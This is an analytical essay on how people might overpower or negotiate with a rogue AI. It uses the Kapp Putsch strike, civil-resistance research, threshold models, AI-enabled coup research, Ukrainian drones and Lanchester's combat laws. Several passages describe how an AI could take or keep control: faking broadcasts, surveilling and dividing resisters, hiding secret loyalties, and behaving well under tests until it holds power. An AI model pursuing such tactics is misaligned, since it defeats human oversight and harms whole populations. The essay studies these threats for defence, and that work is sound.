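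A limited war with an AI would be hard to contain. Human enemies sometimes spare each other's cities or stop at a border because both sides have similar things to protect. Goldstein notes that an AI may have no civilians, cities or territory, and suggests giving AIs land of their own so that both sides have territory to protect. He also recommends measuring AI capabilities better and capping their growth, so that both sides can judge their odds of winning and neither has to fear a shift in the balance of power.

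This reasoning does not cover an AI vastly stronger than humanity, a case Goldstein excludes and compares to people stepping on anthills. A reader of the LessWrong post *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* objects that an AI catastrophe might be less like a rival than like a hurricane or an asteroid, which nobody can negotiate with.

The later history of Mack's settler governments is more encouraging for people facing a weaker AI. He expected these governments to be very hard to remove, yet Rhodesia's white rulers agreed to majority rule in 1979, and South Africa's gave up power through negotiations between 1990 and 1994. Both were under heavy pressure at home and abroad, and white South Africans kept their property and received guarantees about their safety. Strikes and other nonviolent resistance added to the pressure in South Africa because its economy depended on Black workers. People could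 offer an AI a similar deal, such as protected servers in exchange for control of the grid and the weapons. If the AI kept control of either, people would not have overpowered it, only reached a truce.

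## The Kapp Putsch strike and mass nonviolent campaigns

Guerrilla wars usually take years, but in March 1920 German workers and officials defeated an armed takeover of their capital in less than five days, mainly by refusing to work for the men who had seized it. Those men needed other people to carry out their orders, as the British did in India, but unlike the British they could not find replacements in time.

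### Berlin, March 1920

The Treaty of Versailles required Germany to cut its army to 100,000 men. The government therefore had to disband the Freikorps, volunteer units made up largely of former soldiers. One was Hermann Ehrhardt's naval brigade of around 5,000 men, who wore swastikas on their helmets, according to German History in Documents and Images' *The Kapp-Lüttwitz Putsch*. When the defence minister ordered the brigade to disband, General Walther von Lüttwitz, who commanded the troops around Berlin, refused to allow it. He and Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist official, decided to overthrow the republic. On the night of 12 March the minister asked his senior officers to defend the government. Nearly all refused to fire on fellow soldiers, so President Friedrich Ebert and most of the cabinet fled.

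The brigade marched in at six the next morning, set up machine guns at key points and met no resistance. Kapp declared himself chancellor but soon struggled with ordinary tasks. According to Swarthmore College's Global Nonviolent Action Database, he could not publish his manifesto because his press chief had vanished and nobody could find a typist or typewriter. When his troops occupied two newspapers that supported the government, every printer in Berlin walked out within an hour. Telegraph clerks ignored his orders. He asked the state bank for ten million marks, but the officials who could authorise the payment refused to sign, and the cashier rejected Kapp's signature. Kapp's government then told its representatives to take the money by force, but they refused to be "official bank robbers".

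Meanwhile, the trade unions and the Social Democrats in the cabinet had called a general strike. Thousands of Berliners stopped work before the call reached them. As many as 12 million people joined across Germany, about a fifth of the population. Trains and trams stopped. Berlin had no electricity or gas, and water ran short, although the unions had exempted the waterworks. The new government sent an emergency corps of technicians to restore services, and crowds clashed with them. The government also threatened pickets with the death penalty, but the strike kept growing.

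Some of Kapp's colleagues wanted to shoot the union leaders. Kapp and Lüttwitz were unwilling to do this, and they probably could not have relied on their troops to obey. On the night of 16 March a battalion in Berlin mutinied and arrested its officers. The next morning the city's security police, who had accepted the coup at first, demanded that Kapp resign, and he gave up that afternoon.

Other factors also helped defeat the coup. Lüttwitz had given his civilian partners only two days' notice, so they were badly prepared. Britain refused to recognise Kapp's government, and several parties offered the plotters an amnesty if they resigned. Many senior officials and officers sympathised with the coup but were waiting to see who would win. The strike may have mattered partly because it showed them that Kapp was losing.

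The strikers' victory also left the army much as it was. In the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, workers armed themselves during the strike, formed a force of at least 50,000 and tried to start a revolution. Ebert's restored government sent troops against them, including one of the naval brigades it had just tried to disband, and the troops killed more than a thousand rebels. German workers could stop anyone from governing for five days but could not take control of the army's weapons. People would have to do both to overpower an AI, because an AI that kept its weapons could try again to take power.

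An AI in Kapp's position could have written its own manifesto and run the telegraph. If it controlled the bank's software, it could have withdrawn money without anyone's signature. But it would have lost its electricity when the power workers went on strike, unless it had machines to replace them.

### Sharp's theory of power

The American political scientist Gene Sharp built a general theory on cases like this one in *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973). Sharp argued that rulers get all their power from other people, who supply labour, skills, information and money, enforce the rulers' orders, and accept their right to give them. If enough people stop, he argued, the ruler still has offices and a title but can't get anything done. Sharp listed 198 methods of nonviolent resistance, from strikes to social boycotts.

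In Sharp's account, nonviolent resistance can succeed without changing the ruler's mind. Some rulers do come to agree with the protesters, and others make concessions because they would lose too much by fighting on. But a ruler who still wants to fight can also lose because nobody will carry out the orders. People could count on only this last outcome against a rogue AI, since it may have no conscience to appeal to.

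Sharp and Jenkins, in *The Anti-Coup*, applied the theory to sudden seizures of the state. Plotters usually take the government buildings, the military and police headquarters, and the control centres for transport and communications, and expect political control to follow. Noncooperation can prevent that. But successful coups are usually complete within 48 hours, and people who oppose one often submit because they don't know what else to do. Sharp and Jenkins therefore wanted civil servants, unions and the public to decide beforehand which orders they would refuse. The staff of power stations and data centres could make similar plans, which would be even more necessary against an AI because it could send false orders in the name of the legal government.

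An important weakness of the theory here is that a ruler may not depend on the people who are resisting. The peace researcher Johan Galtung argued that nonviolent resistance becomes less effective as the social distance between the two sides grows. Indonesia, for example, invaded East Timor in 1975 and had crushed the territory's guerrillas by 1980. Nearly a third of the population died. Indonesia did not need East Timorese labour, so a strike there would have achieved little.

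The East Timorese resistance turned mainly to nonviolent protest in the late 1980s. In November 1991 Indonesian troops killed more than 200 people at a funeral procession in Dili, the capital, and a British film-maker recorded the killings. Afterwards the movement concentrated on people Indonesia's rulers did depend on. It worked with Indonesian opposition groups, staged sit-ins at Western embassies in Jakarta, and helped to persuade the US Congress to cut military training funds. Indonesia's dictator lost power in 1998, and the following year nearly 80 per cent of East Timorese voters chose independence.

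People resisting an AI would also need to find out whose cooperation it relied on. A strike by teachers probably wouldn't harm it, but one by a few thousand grid engineers might stop it. If the AI relied on nobody, they would have no equivalent of the Indonesian opposition to win over.

### How often nonviolent campaigns succeed

In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), the political scientists Maria Stephan and Erica Chenoweth compared nonviolent and violent resistance across 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Most campaigns aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence for a territory. Stephan and Chenoweth took the nonviolent campaigns from earlier research and asked experts to check the list. They took the violent ones mainly from a database of wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths. They counted a campaign as violent if it committed a significant amount of violence.

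A campaign counted as a success if it reached its stated goal within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the result. By this test, 53 per cent of nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of violent ones. Stephan and Chenoweth give several reasons for the difference. More people can join a movement that doesn't ask them to fight, and soldiers who would fire at guerrillas may hesitate to fire at an unarmed crowd. If they do fire, the killing may turn more people against the government.

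The comparison probably overstates how well nonviolence works, because a movement that the police crush in its first week may never enter the records. Stephan and Chenoweth call this the study's major limitation. Movements also did not choose their methods at random. People may turn to violence against governments that have already withstood peaceful protest, and those governments would be harder to defeat by any method.

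In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, Chenoweth (2020) extended the count to 628 campaigns up to 2019, of which 325 were mainly nonviolent. The results for the 565 that had ended were similar, although only successes within a year of a campaign's peak now counted.

| Outcome | Nonviolent | Violent |
|---|---|---|
| Success, 1900–2019 | 51% | 26% |
| Limited success, 1900–2019 | 16% | 12% |
| Failure, 1900–2019 | 33% | 61% |
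| Success since 2010 | under 34% | 8% |

Both methods did poorly in the last row. In the 1990s, 65 per cent of nonviolent campaigns succeeded. People started 96 between 2010 and 2019, more than in any earlier decade, but a far smaller share reached their goals. Chenoweth (2022), in *Can nonviolent resistance survive COVID-19?*, put success rates at their lowest in more than a century.

Governments have learned from earlier uprisings. They infiltrate movements, try to provoke them into violence and spread propaganda online. But Chenoweth mainly blames changes in the movements themselves. At their peaks, campaigns in the 1990s involved an average of 2.7 per cent of the population, compared with 1.3 per cent since 2010. More than half of recent campaigns had a violent fringe, up from about a third. Social media now lets organisers fill a square within days, but the people who turn up may have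 no plan for the following month, and the police can read the same messages.

Recent movements also rely too much on marches. In an interview published by Harvard's Belfer Center, Chenoweth said that the vast majority of successful nonviolent movements had done far more than demonstrate. Many held partial or full general strikes. The difference would matter even more against an AI, because a march pressures a government that worries about its popularity, whereas a strike removes something the opponent needs.

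### When soldiers change sides

Stephan and Chenoweth estimated that nonviolent campaigns that caused security forces to defect were 46 times as likely to succeed as those that did not, the largest effect they measured. They counted only large-scale breakdowns in which soldiers or police stopped carrying out orders, not individual desertions.

That number is easy to misread because it multiplies the odds of success against failure, not the percentage chance. If a campaign has one chance of succeeding for every ten of failing, multiplying those odds by 46 gives 46 chances of success for every ten of failure, or about an 82 per cent chance of success (leaving out limited successes). The estimate is also imprecise because it rests on only 94 campaigns.

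Stephan and Chenoweth did not record whether soldiers defected before or after the government began to lose. In Berlin the battalion mutinied on the fourth day, when the strike had already paralysed the country, so some defections must be a result of a campaign's success as well as a cause of it. Defections occurred in about 52 per cent of the successful nonviolent campaigns. Nearly half therefore succeeded without any, although officials or business leaders may have withdrawn their support instead. Stephan and Chenoweth expected nonviolent campaigns to cause more defections than violent ones, but they found no significant difference.

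Governments rarely survive for long once their own soldiers stop obeying them. In Harvard Gazette's *Why nonviolent resistance beats violent force in effecting social, political change* (2019), Chenoweth lists such shifts of loyalty among the four things a campaign needs, along with large, diverse and sustained participation. A crowd can win soldiers over partly because it is likely to include their relatives and neighbours, which robots don't have.

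### The 3.5 per cent rule

Activists know Chenoweth's work mostly for the figure of 3.5 per cent. In a 2013 talk, Chenoweth reported that no campaign in the data had failed once that share of the population had taken part in a peak event. One organiser told Harvard Magazine that the figure had become "kind of a golden rule" (*The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy*, 2025). That share would be about 12 million people in the United States and nearly 290 million worldwide.

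According to the Commons Library, an online collection for activists, the count covers people at one event, usually the largest demonstration, not everyone who joined over several months. A crowd that size usually has many more supporters at home. It can disrupt the economy and may convince officials that the government will fall.

Chenoweth (2024), in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, now calls the rule a tendency, not a law. Most successful nonviolent movements never reached 3.5 per cent of the population, and at least one that did still failed. That was the Bahraini uprising that began in 2011, in which more than 6 per cent took part at its peak. Chenoweth also warns that the older movements reached the threshold after years of organising, without aiming for it, and that a movement that gathers the same crowd without that work may be weaker.

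Bahrain's monarchy had protected itself against defection by its security forces. Most of Bahrain's citizens are Shia Muslims, but the monarchy recruited these forces almost entirely from Sunnis, including many foreigners. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates also sent about 1,500 soldiers and police. Few of these men had family in the crowds, and they cleared the protesters' main camp in March 2011. The monarchy resembled an AI with its own robots in that the people it was suppressing had little influence over the forces it used.

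### Nepal and Iran

In September 2025 Nepal's government blocked 26 social media platforms, including Facebook and YouTube. Young people who were already angry about corruption marched on parliament in Kathmandu on 8 September, and the police killed 19 people. The government lifted the ban that night, but the next day crowds burned parliament, the Supreme Court and politicians' homes. The prime minister, K. P. Sharma Oli, resigned. The army rescued ministers but did not fight to keep the government in office. More than 70 people died in the unrest. Thousands of people debated who should lead the country on the chat service Discord. On 12 September the president appointed a former chief justice, Sushila Karki, who led an interim government until elections in March 2026.

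The uprising was mostly unarmed, but it was violent. It quickly brought down an unpopular coalition government that the army did not want to save. The protesters did not take control of the army, which decided for itself when to restore order.

Iran's protesters faced a state that was ready to kill on a much larger scale. Merchants in Tehran closed their shops on 28 December 2025 after the currency collapsed, and protests against the Islamic Republic spread across the country. On 8 January 2026, as crowds grew, the government cut off the internet and much of the telephone network. The security forces then killed thousands of people within a few days. The government admitted to more than 3,000 deaths, and human rights groups thought the number was far higher. The protests soon subsided. The government stayed in power, and no large part of the security forces defected.

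The Islamic Republic learned from the strikes of 1978 and from the Shah's army, which had been reluctant to save him. It built the Revolutionary Guards as a separate force with its own businesses and a strong interest in the government's survival. Neither uprising proves that a general strike would fail against such a force, because no strike on the scale of 1978 took place in January 2026.

### Why people who agree may not act

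Iran's protesters also faced a problem that exists even where there are few police. People may all want the same thing and still do nothing, because each is waiting for others to act. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how this happens in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). A person's threshold is the number of others who must already be acting before they join. Someone with a threshold of 0 will start alone, while someone with a threshold of 99 joins only when 99 others have.

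If 100 people in a square have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 starts shouting a slogan. That is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Two people are now shouting, so the person with threshold 2 joins, and this continues until all 100 are shouting.

If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, and nobody else changed, the protest would end with the first person's shout. Two people would be willing to join once two others were acting, but only one would be. The average threshold would rise only from 49.5 to 49.51. A journalist would report a mass uprising in one square and a lone eccentric in the other, although the two crowds hold almost identical opinions.

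The general rule is simple. At each step, count everyone whose threshold is no higher than the number already acting. If the count is larger than that number, more people join. If the two are equal, the protest stops growing. The same rule shows how an AI could stop a protest, and how organisers could start one:

| Change | People who act |
|---|---|
| None: thresholds run from 0 to 99 | 100 |
| The person with threshold 1 has threshold 2 | 1 |
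| Police arrest the person with threshold 0 beforehand | 0 |
| Police arrest the person with threshold 50 beforehand | 50 |
| Fear raises everyone's threshold by one | 0 |
| Each person can see only half of those acting | 1 |
| One person has threshold 2 instead of 1, but organisers persuade someone else to start | 100 |

Real crowds are less fragile than this. In a city of a million, thousands of people have similar thresholds, so a single arrest seldom stops a protest. People also pay more attention to friends and colleagues than to the total number of protesters. But the model explains why unions were important in Berlin. A union can bring out a whole factory at once, so workers don't have to join one by one. Ebert's public appeal also helped, because every worker knew that the others had heard it. People fighting an AI would need organisations like unions, and would have to build them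 beforehand.

### Hidden preferences and surveillance

Granovetter assumed that people can see who is acting. The economist Timur Kuran added that they usually can't see what others think. In *Now Out of Never* (1991), about the revolutions in Eastern Europe, Kuran described how people under a dictatorship pretend to support it, which Kuran called preference falsification. Hiding an opinion is uncomfortable, but people who express it can lose their jobs or suffer worse. As the opposition grows, speaking out becomes safer. A person's threshold is the point at which speaking out becomes easier than pretending.

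Everyone may therefore hate the government while believing that most other people support it. Neither the rulers nor the opposition knows how close a revolution is. In East Germany, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig on 9 October 1989. The security forces held back, larger crowds marched in the following weeks, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. Kuran cites a survey in which 76 per cent of East Germans said the revolution had taken them completely by surprise, and only 5 per cent said they had expected it.

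Surveillance makes people more afraid, which raises their thresholds for joining in, and it shows the rulers who is only pretending to support them. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 staff and nearly twice as many informers in a country of 16 million, but they still could not listen to everyone, as an AI with access to phones and messages could. It would identify people who were close to acting before they recognised this in each other, and could arrest, bribe or distract them.

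But East Germany's government fell even though its secret police had files on millions of people and thousands of armed men were ready to use force in Leipzig that October. The Soviet Union would not send its troops to help, and local commanders chose not to shoot. Surveillance would have been far more effective if the rulers had also had forces certain to obey.

Control of communications can be just as damaging. Berlin had no newspapers during the 1920 strike, but the telephones worked, news agencies posted reports in their windows, and a government aeroplane dropped leaflets announcing the collapse of the coup. An AI that ran the networks could hide a strike in one city from workers in the next. It could also broadcast a convincing fake of the president calling the strike off. Workers in each region might then give up, believing they were alone.

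Cutting off communications can backfire, though. Nepal's ban on social media brought people into the streets. When Egypt's government shut down the internet in January 2011, protests spread to more parts of Cairo. The political scientist Navid Hassanpour argued that the shutdown helped spread them because people who could no longer follow events at home went out to see for themselves. An AI might do better to leave the network running and quietly change what people saw on it. To guard against that, people would need ways to reach each other that no software controlled, such as printed notices, couriers and meetings arranged in advance.

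### Soldiers who cannot refuse

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, considers how this changes when machines replace soldiers and officials. It focuses mainly on the risk that a small group of people, such as a head of state or the leaders of an AI company, will use AI to seize power.

Coup leaders have always needed soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse or warn someone, and this deters many leaders from trying. AI systems that did these jobs would remove the deterrent. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways this could happen:

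- A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to him personally and not to the law.
- Someone who helps to build the systems could give them a secret loyalty that tests do not detect. They could then pass it on to the AI systems they help to build.
- A few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use millions of copies to plan the coup, hack into other forces' systems or design weapons.

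The machines would not have to replace a whole army, since a few battalions have been enough for some past coups when the rest of the army did not intervene. Ehrhardt took Berlin with about 5,000 men. But Kapp then needed typists, cashiers, railwaymen and power workers, who influenced the outcome far more than the soldiers did. A modern Kapp could replace the typists and cashiers with AI and, with enough robots, the railwaymen and power workers too. How many people those systems would still need is a separate question.

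Some protection would remain while automation was incomplete. If people staffed half the army, they could fight the automated half or refuse to support it. Mutinies are also easier to start when soldiers know machines are about to replace them, because they have less to lose. But the government could automate the most important units first, much as the British kept the artillery in European hands after the Indian Rebellion of 1857.

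### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

Machines could also be better than human soldiers at refusing illegal orders, which soldiers often obey out of fear, habit or loyalty to their comrades. A developer could train an AI officer to reject any order to fire on peaceful protesters or arrest members of parliament. A million copies would then refuse together, without waiting for enough others to refuse first, and the government would have no families to threaten. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers and governments build AI systems to follow the law and to refuse to help with coups. They also want independent experts to test the systems for secret loyalties, and governments to divide control of military AI so that no one person commands enough of it to seize power.

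If these measures worked, a leader like Kapp would face an army that refused to march. But a government could order its own version without the restrictions, or change the law first so that its orders were lawful. The measures also depend on the AI receiving accurate information. Someone who controlled that information could falsely report that the protesters were armed, or that parliament had voted to dissolve itself.

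Refusal of unlawful orders is a much weaker protection against a rogue AI. An AI officer refuses such orders because training has given it the right goals, which a rogue AI lacks. A rogue AI may have passed every test of lawfulness by behaving well until it had power. The ability to refuse would even help it by letting it refuse orders to stand down. A single copy's refusal would not be enough either, since the July attack on Hugging Face went ahead without the agent that objected.

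A reader of the LessWrong post about *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that anyone who attempts an AI-enabled coup would make it very easy for a misaligned AI to take power, because the plotters would have to trust the AI with the coup and could not easily have people oversee it at the same time. The Tlaxcaltecs in Mexico misjudged an ally in a similar way, although they had an army of their own.

Machines could still help people by refusing orders if the rogue AI did not control all of them. Suppose it runs the grid and one company's robots, while the police use drones from another company with a different AI. Those drones might reject the rogue AI's orders, and they could be as valuable to people as the battalion that mutinied in Berlin. Governments could make this more likely by buying from several developers. They could also build some limits into the hardware, such as a weapon that will not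 fire until a person turns a key, though a rogue AI could try to persuade, bribe or threaten the person holding the key.

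## Drones and ground robots in Ukraine

The war between Russia and Ukraine is the best evidence so far of what uncrewed weapons do to a large human force. Drones now cause most of the casualties at the front, and ground robots carry supplies along roads where a truck would be destroyed, though people command both armies and steer most of the machines. An AI fighting a human population would probably begin with machines like these, because armies already own so many of them.

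### What drones have done to the Russian army

The typical weapon is a first-person-view drone, a small aircraft with four rotors and an explosive charge. Its pilot wears goggles that show the view from its camera and crashes it into a soldier or vehicle. Ukraine made about 2.2 million drones of all kinds in 2024, according to *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025). Struck-Feshchenko (2026) reports in *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* that by July 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky put production at 10 million a year and the target at 20 million. A month earlier a senior defence official had put the figure at only four million, according to Korshak (2026) in *Ukrainian Military Calls on NATO Allies*. They may have been counting different things. Ukraine also makes about 300 long-range drones a day and plans to make 1,000, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch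 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026).

Ukraine's defence ministry says its drones killed or wounded 302,000 Russian soldiers between January and 25 October 2026. The highest monthly total was almost 34,000, in March (Rushton, 2026, *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January*). The ministry checks each case against video (h.ua, 2026, *Дрони ЗСУ задепонували або поранили 302 тисячі російських військових*). Drone units earn points for confirmed hits and exchange them for equipment, so they have a good reason to film their successes and perhaps to claim doubtful ones.

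The General Staff's separate count of Russian losses rose from about 1.21 million at the start of the year to 1.58 million in late October. If both counts are right, drones caused about four-fifths of Russian casualties in that period. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) reports that former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov credits drones with 95 per cent of battlefield strikes. However, many strikes hit equipment or miss. All these figures come from one side in the war.

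Drones also make wounds deadlier by attacking the vehicles that evacuate the wounded. Ukrainian commanders say up to 70 per cent of Russian casualties now die, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s Soldiers Are Increasingly Dying Instead of Being Wounded*. Russian military bloggers estimate that a soldier who reaches certain parts of the front survives for 20 to 35 minutes on average, as CBS News' *Some Russian soldiers last just minutes on front lines against Ukraine's drones* reports.

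Even so, these losses had not driven the Russian army out of Ukraine. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, linked a jump in Russian losses in October to a hidden mobilisation, which would mean Russia was sending more men. Ukraine's drones were causing about 1,000 casualties a day, and at that rate they would take about 27 years to kill or wound 10 million people. An AI with more drones could do it faster, and fear might stop people fighting much sooner.

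### Ground robots and the positions they have taken

Drones can spot and hit almost anything that moves within 20 kilometres of the front. Ordinary vehicles can no longer bring food and ammunition through this zone or take casualties out of it, so Ukraine uses remotely driven carts on wheels or tracks. Almost every brigade now has a company or battalion of them, according to *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (Farrell, 2026). The carts completed 7,511 missions in January 2026 and 31,398 in October. They completed another 31,769 in November, which brought the eleven-month total to 203,019, according to *Более 200 тысяч миссий за 11 месяцев* (UNN, 2026). The great majority were simple supply runs.

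Robots have occasionally taken ground. In April 2026 Zelensky announced that drones and ground robots had captured a Russian position without infantry for the first time, and that its defenders had surrendered (Euromaidan Press, *No infantry*, 2026). He didn't identify the operation (404 Media, *Ukraine Says Russians are Surrendering to Robots*). Ukraine's Third Assault Brigade had described a similar surrender in July 2025. In both cases the robots succeeded because the soldiers facing them preferred captivity to death. Defenders who expected a rogue AI to kill its prisoners would have less reason to surrender.

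More often, robots attack first and soldiers follow. In Operation Vivaldi, Ukrainian robots broke into Russian lines and cleared the way for infantry, according to The Cipher Brief's *How Ukraine’s Ground Robots Are Changing the Battlefield* (2026). In the autumn, Russian drones defeated a larger robot attack made without soldiers. Russian sources described 28 robots advancing near the town of Lyman with grenade launchers, anti-tank weapons and explosive charges, according to Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, thinks the defeat matters little, because Ukrainian factories are producing tens of thousands of these machines and a later attack of the same size may succeed.

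Russia has found its own robots harder to replace. Ukraine says it hit more than 4,000 of them in 2026, and that Russia has had to send troops and armoured vehicles on supply runs instead (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*). The General Staff's own count is lower, at 3,213 since 2022. Russia could use soldiers instead when it ran short of robots, but an AI with no human followers would not have that option.

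### Jamming, weather and batteries

Human pilots still fly most of the drones in this war, so these drones need a link to their pilots. Enemy jammers can drown out a radio signal, and hills or bad weather can block it. A fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind the machine can't be jammed, but it limits the machine's range, and shrapnel or rough ground can cut it. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) describes these links as a major obstacle to replacing infantry with robots.

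A machine that steers itself doesn't need a link to an operator. Ukraine's defence ministry reports that some of its drones can finish a mission after losing contact with the operator. Usually the pilot chooses a target and software guides the drone over the last stretch. Ground robots are less able to steer themselves. RAND describes software that can point out enemy positions but can't drive a robot across a battlefield, which is at least as hard as driving in London. To drive itself, the robot would have to carry a powerful computer, which adds to its cost, or use a distant one, which requires a link.

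A rogue AI could replace every pilot with a copy of itself. That would remove the shortage of trained pilots, and the copies would never tire. But copies running in a data centre would need the same links to their machines as human pilots do, so people with jammers could still cut them off.

Battery life, weather and terrain also limit drones and ground robots. A small attack drone usually flies for less than half an hour, and cold weather drains its battery faster. Fog blocks its camera's view, and ice or strong wind can bring it down. Ground robots get stuck in mud and can't climb, jump or wade as infantry can.

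Most attack drones are used up like ammunition. If Ukraine makes between four million and 10 million drones a year, that is between 11 and 27 for each Russian soldier that drones kill or wound. Many of them scout, carry supplies or hit equipment, and others miss or are lost to jamming. An AI fighting this way would need a steady supply of new drones as well as a large initial stock.

### The people behind the machines

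A robot that carries ammunition to the front saves a driver from being shot at, but someone still has to steer it. RAND points out that remote control therefore does not greatly reduce how many people an army needs. A small drone crew might have one person flying, another watching for targets, and a third fitting batteries and explosives. Ground robots make about 1,000 trips a day, and someone has to load and charge the robot before each trip. Mechanics repair the robots that come back.

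The factories need many more people. If assembling and testing a small drone took four hours, making 10 million drones a year would occupy 20,000 full-time workers. The four-hour figure is only illustrative, and the total leaves out everyone who makes the motors, batteries, cameras, chips and explosives. Many of those parts come from China, so an AI that controlled every Ukrainian drone and factory would still depend on workers there.

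Armies had the same problem with their first aircraft. In the preface to *Aircraft in Warfare* (Lanchester, 1916), Major-General David Henderson, the head of British military aviation, objected to comparing one aeroplane with one cavalryman, because a single aeroplane took up the time of about twelve officers and men.

With 2026 software, an AI could take over flying the drones and much of the planning, but it would still need loaders, mechanics and assembly workers. If those workers walked out, as Berlin's power workers did in 1920, the AI could use only the drones that were already charged, armed and ready to launch.

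### Could robots hold a town?

Controlling a town takes years, much longer than the few hours needed to capture a position. In late 2025 Ukraine's Third Army Corps said that a robot with a heavy machine gun had covered one position for 45 days. Soldiers had to reload and service it about every two days. A robot can therefore stop an enemy from crossing open ground for weeks, which is part of what infantry do.

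Russian drone pilots across the river from Kherson, in southern Ukraine, have hunted civilians in the city since 2024, attacking pedestrians, buses and ambulances. A United Nations commission found in 2025 that these attacks were crimes against humanity. The attacks drove thousands of people from their homes but did not give Russia control of the city. Ukrainian officials kept working there, and crews kept repairing the damage.

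An AI could use drones in the same way to enforce a curfew, by killing anyone who went outside. That might be enough if it only needed to keep people out of its way. To govern a town, it would also have to search houses, question witnesses, guard prisoners and make people go to work. No army in Ukraine has shown that robots can do these jobs without human police. The robots would have to climb stairs and open locked doors, and residents could tip them over or throw paint on their cameras. If the AI needed the town's electricians, it would also have to keep them alive and working, which would be difficult under a curfew enforced by drones.

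### Lanchester's laws

The engineer Frederick Lanchester concluded that the advantage of greater numbers in battle depends on how the two sides fight.

Suppose people and machines shoot at each other across open ground, and everyone can aim at any enemy. Each machine disables a certain number of people a day, and each person disables a certain (probably tiny) number of machines. The daily losses are:

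people lost = people disabled per machine × number of machines

machines lost = machines disabled per person × number of people

The sides are evenly matched if each loses the same fraction of its force every day, because the ratio between them then never changes. Working this out gives Lanchester's square law:

fighting strength = effectiveness × numbers²

A larger force has two advantages, because it fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. Lanchester gives the example of a machine-gunner who can do as much damage as 16 riflemen. By his square law, replacing 1,000 riflemen takes 250 of these machine-gunners, rather than the 63 that their firepower alone would suggest. Each machine-gunner attracts the fire that four riflemen would have shared, so he lasts only a quarter as long.

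Hand-to-hand combat is different. If a thousand swordsmen meet a hundred in a narrow pass, only a few on each side can fight at once, and the rest have to wait. Losses then depend on how good each fighter is and not on how many are waiting. This gives the linear law:

fighting strength = effectiveness × numbers

The linear law also applies when both sides fire blindly into an area where they know the enemy is. A larger force fires more shots, but it also gives the enemy more people to hit by chance.

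### Ten million people against 100,000 machines

If 10 million armed people fight 100,000 machines, the people outnumber the machines by 100 to one. Under the linear law, the two sides break even if each machine disables people 100 times as fast as one person disables machines. Under the square law, each machine has to disable people 10,000 times as fast (100 × 100).

The gap between the laws is just as wide if we fix the quality of the machines and ask how many the AI would need:

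| Each machine is worth | Machines needed, square law | Machines needed, linear law |
|---|---|---|
| 100 people | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| 1,000 people | 316,000 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 people | 100,000 | 1,000 |

The square law favours people only if they fight together. If the 10 million attacked in 100 separate groups of 100,000, one after another, their total strength would fall to a hundredth. Machines worth 100 people each could then match them, just as under the linear law. An AI that kept people divided in this way, by jamming telephones and blocking roads, could gain as much as by making every machine 100 times as deadly.

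People would also need to get close. Lanchester imagines 1,200 riflemen facing 100 machine-gunners, each worth 16 riflemen, at a range where both sides fire blindly. The riflemen lose 16 men for every machine-gunner they kill, so they run out first. If they charge to a range where they can aim, they win even if half of them die on the way, because 600² is more than twice 16 × 100². In Ukraine such a charge would have to cross up to 20 kilometres under drone surveillance. People who already live next to the AI's machines and power lines would have much less ground to cross.

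The square law may overestimate a crowd's strength even when everyone can aim. *Lanchester combat models* (MacKay, 2005) describes a few very effective units surrounded by targets. The few never have to search for someone to shoot, while most of the crowd can't get into position to shoot back. MacKay assumes that each of the few faces the same danger however large the crowd is.

If 100,000 machines, each worth 1,000 people, fight 10 million people on these terms, only about 67,000 people are left when half the machines are gone. The machines then win easily, although the ordinary square law predicts that the people would win by a wide margin. If each machine is worth only 100 people, about six million people are left at the same point, and the people win.

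### Omdurman, 1898

At the Battle of Omdurman, in Sudan, a large army attacked a smaller one that had much better weapons. On 2 September 1898, a force under the British general Herbert Kitchener met the army of the Khalifa, the ruler of an independent Islamic state. Kitchener had 8,200 British and 17,600 Egyptian and Sudanese soldiers, with 44 artillery pieces and 20 Maxims, an early type of machine gun. Ten river steamers carried 36 more artillery pieces and 24 more Maxims. The Khalifa probably had about 50,000 men, according to British Battles' *Battle of Omdurman*, though other estimates are as low as 35,000.

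The Khalifa's men attacked across open ground in daylight. EBSCO's *Battle of Omdurman* describes how even Egyptian soldiers with obsolete rifles stopped them at 500 yards, far beyond the effective range of the Khalifa's best-armed troops. Kitchener's army had 48 dead and 434 wounded. At least 10,000 of the Khalifa's men died, and perhaps 25,000 were killed or wounded in total. Britain and Egypt then took over Sudan.

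The Khalifa had almost twice as many men, so to win, each of Kitchener's soldiers had to be as effective as about two of the Khalifa's under the linear law, or four under the square law. The casualties imply that each was as effective as about 52 under the linear law and 76 under the square law. Both laws predict that Kitchener would win, so the battle can't show which of them is right. To beat him, the Khalifa would have needed about 225,000 men under the square law and 1.3 million under the linear law.

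The details of the fighting fit MacKay's version better than the square law. Extra men did little for the Khalifa because few got close enough to hurt anyone. His men did much better in the one place where the two sides fought hand to hand. About 400 British cavalrymen, the 21st Lancers, charged what looked like a small group and rode into a much larger one hidden in a dry watercourse. The Lancers made up less than 2 per cent of Kitchener's army, but their 70 or so killed and wounded were about 15 per cent of its casualties.

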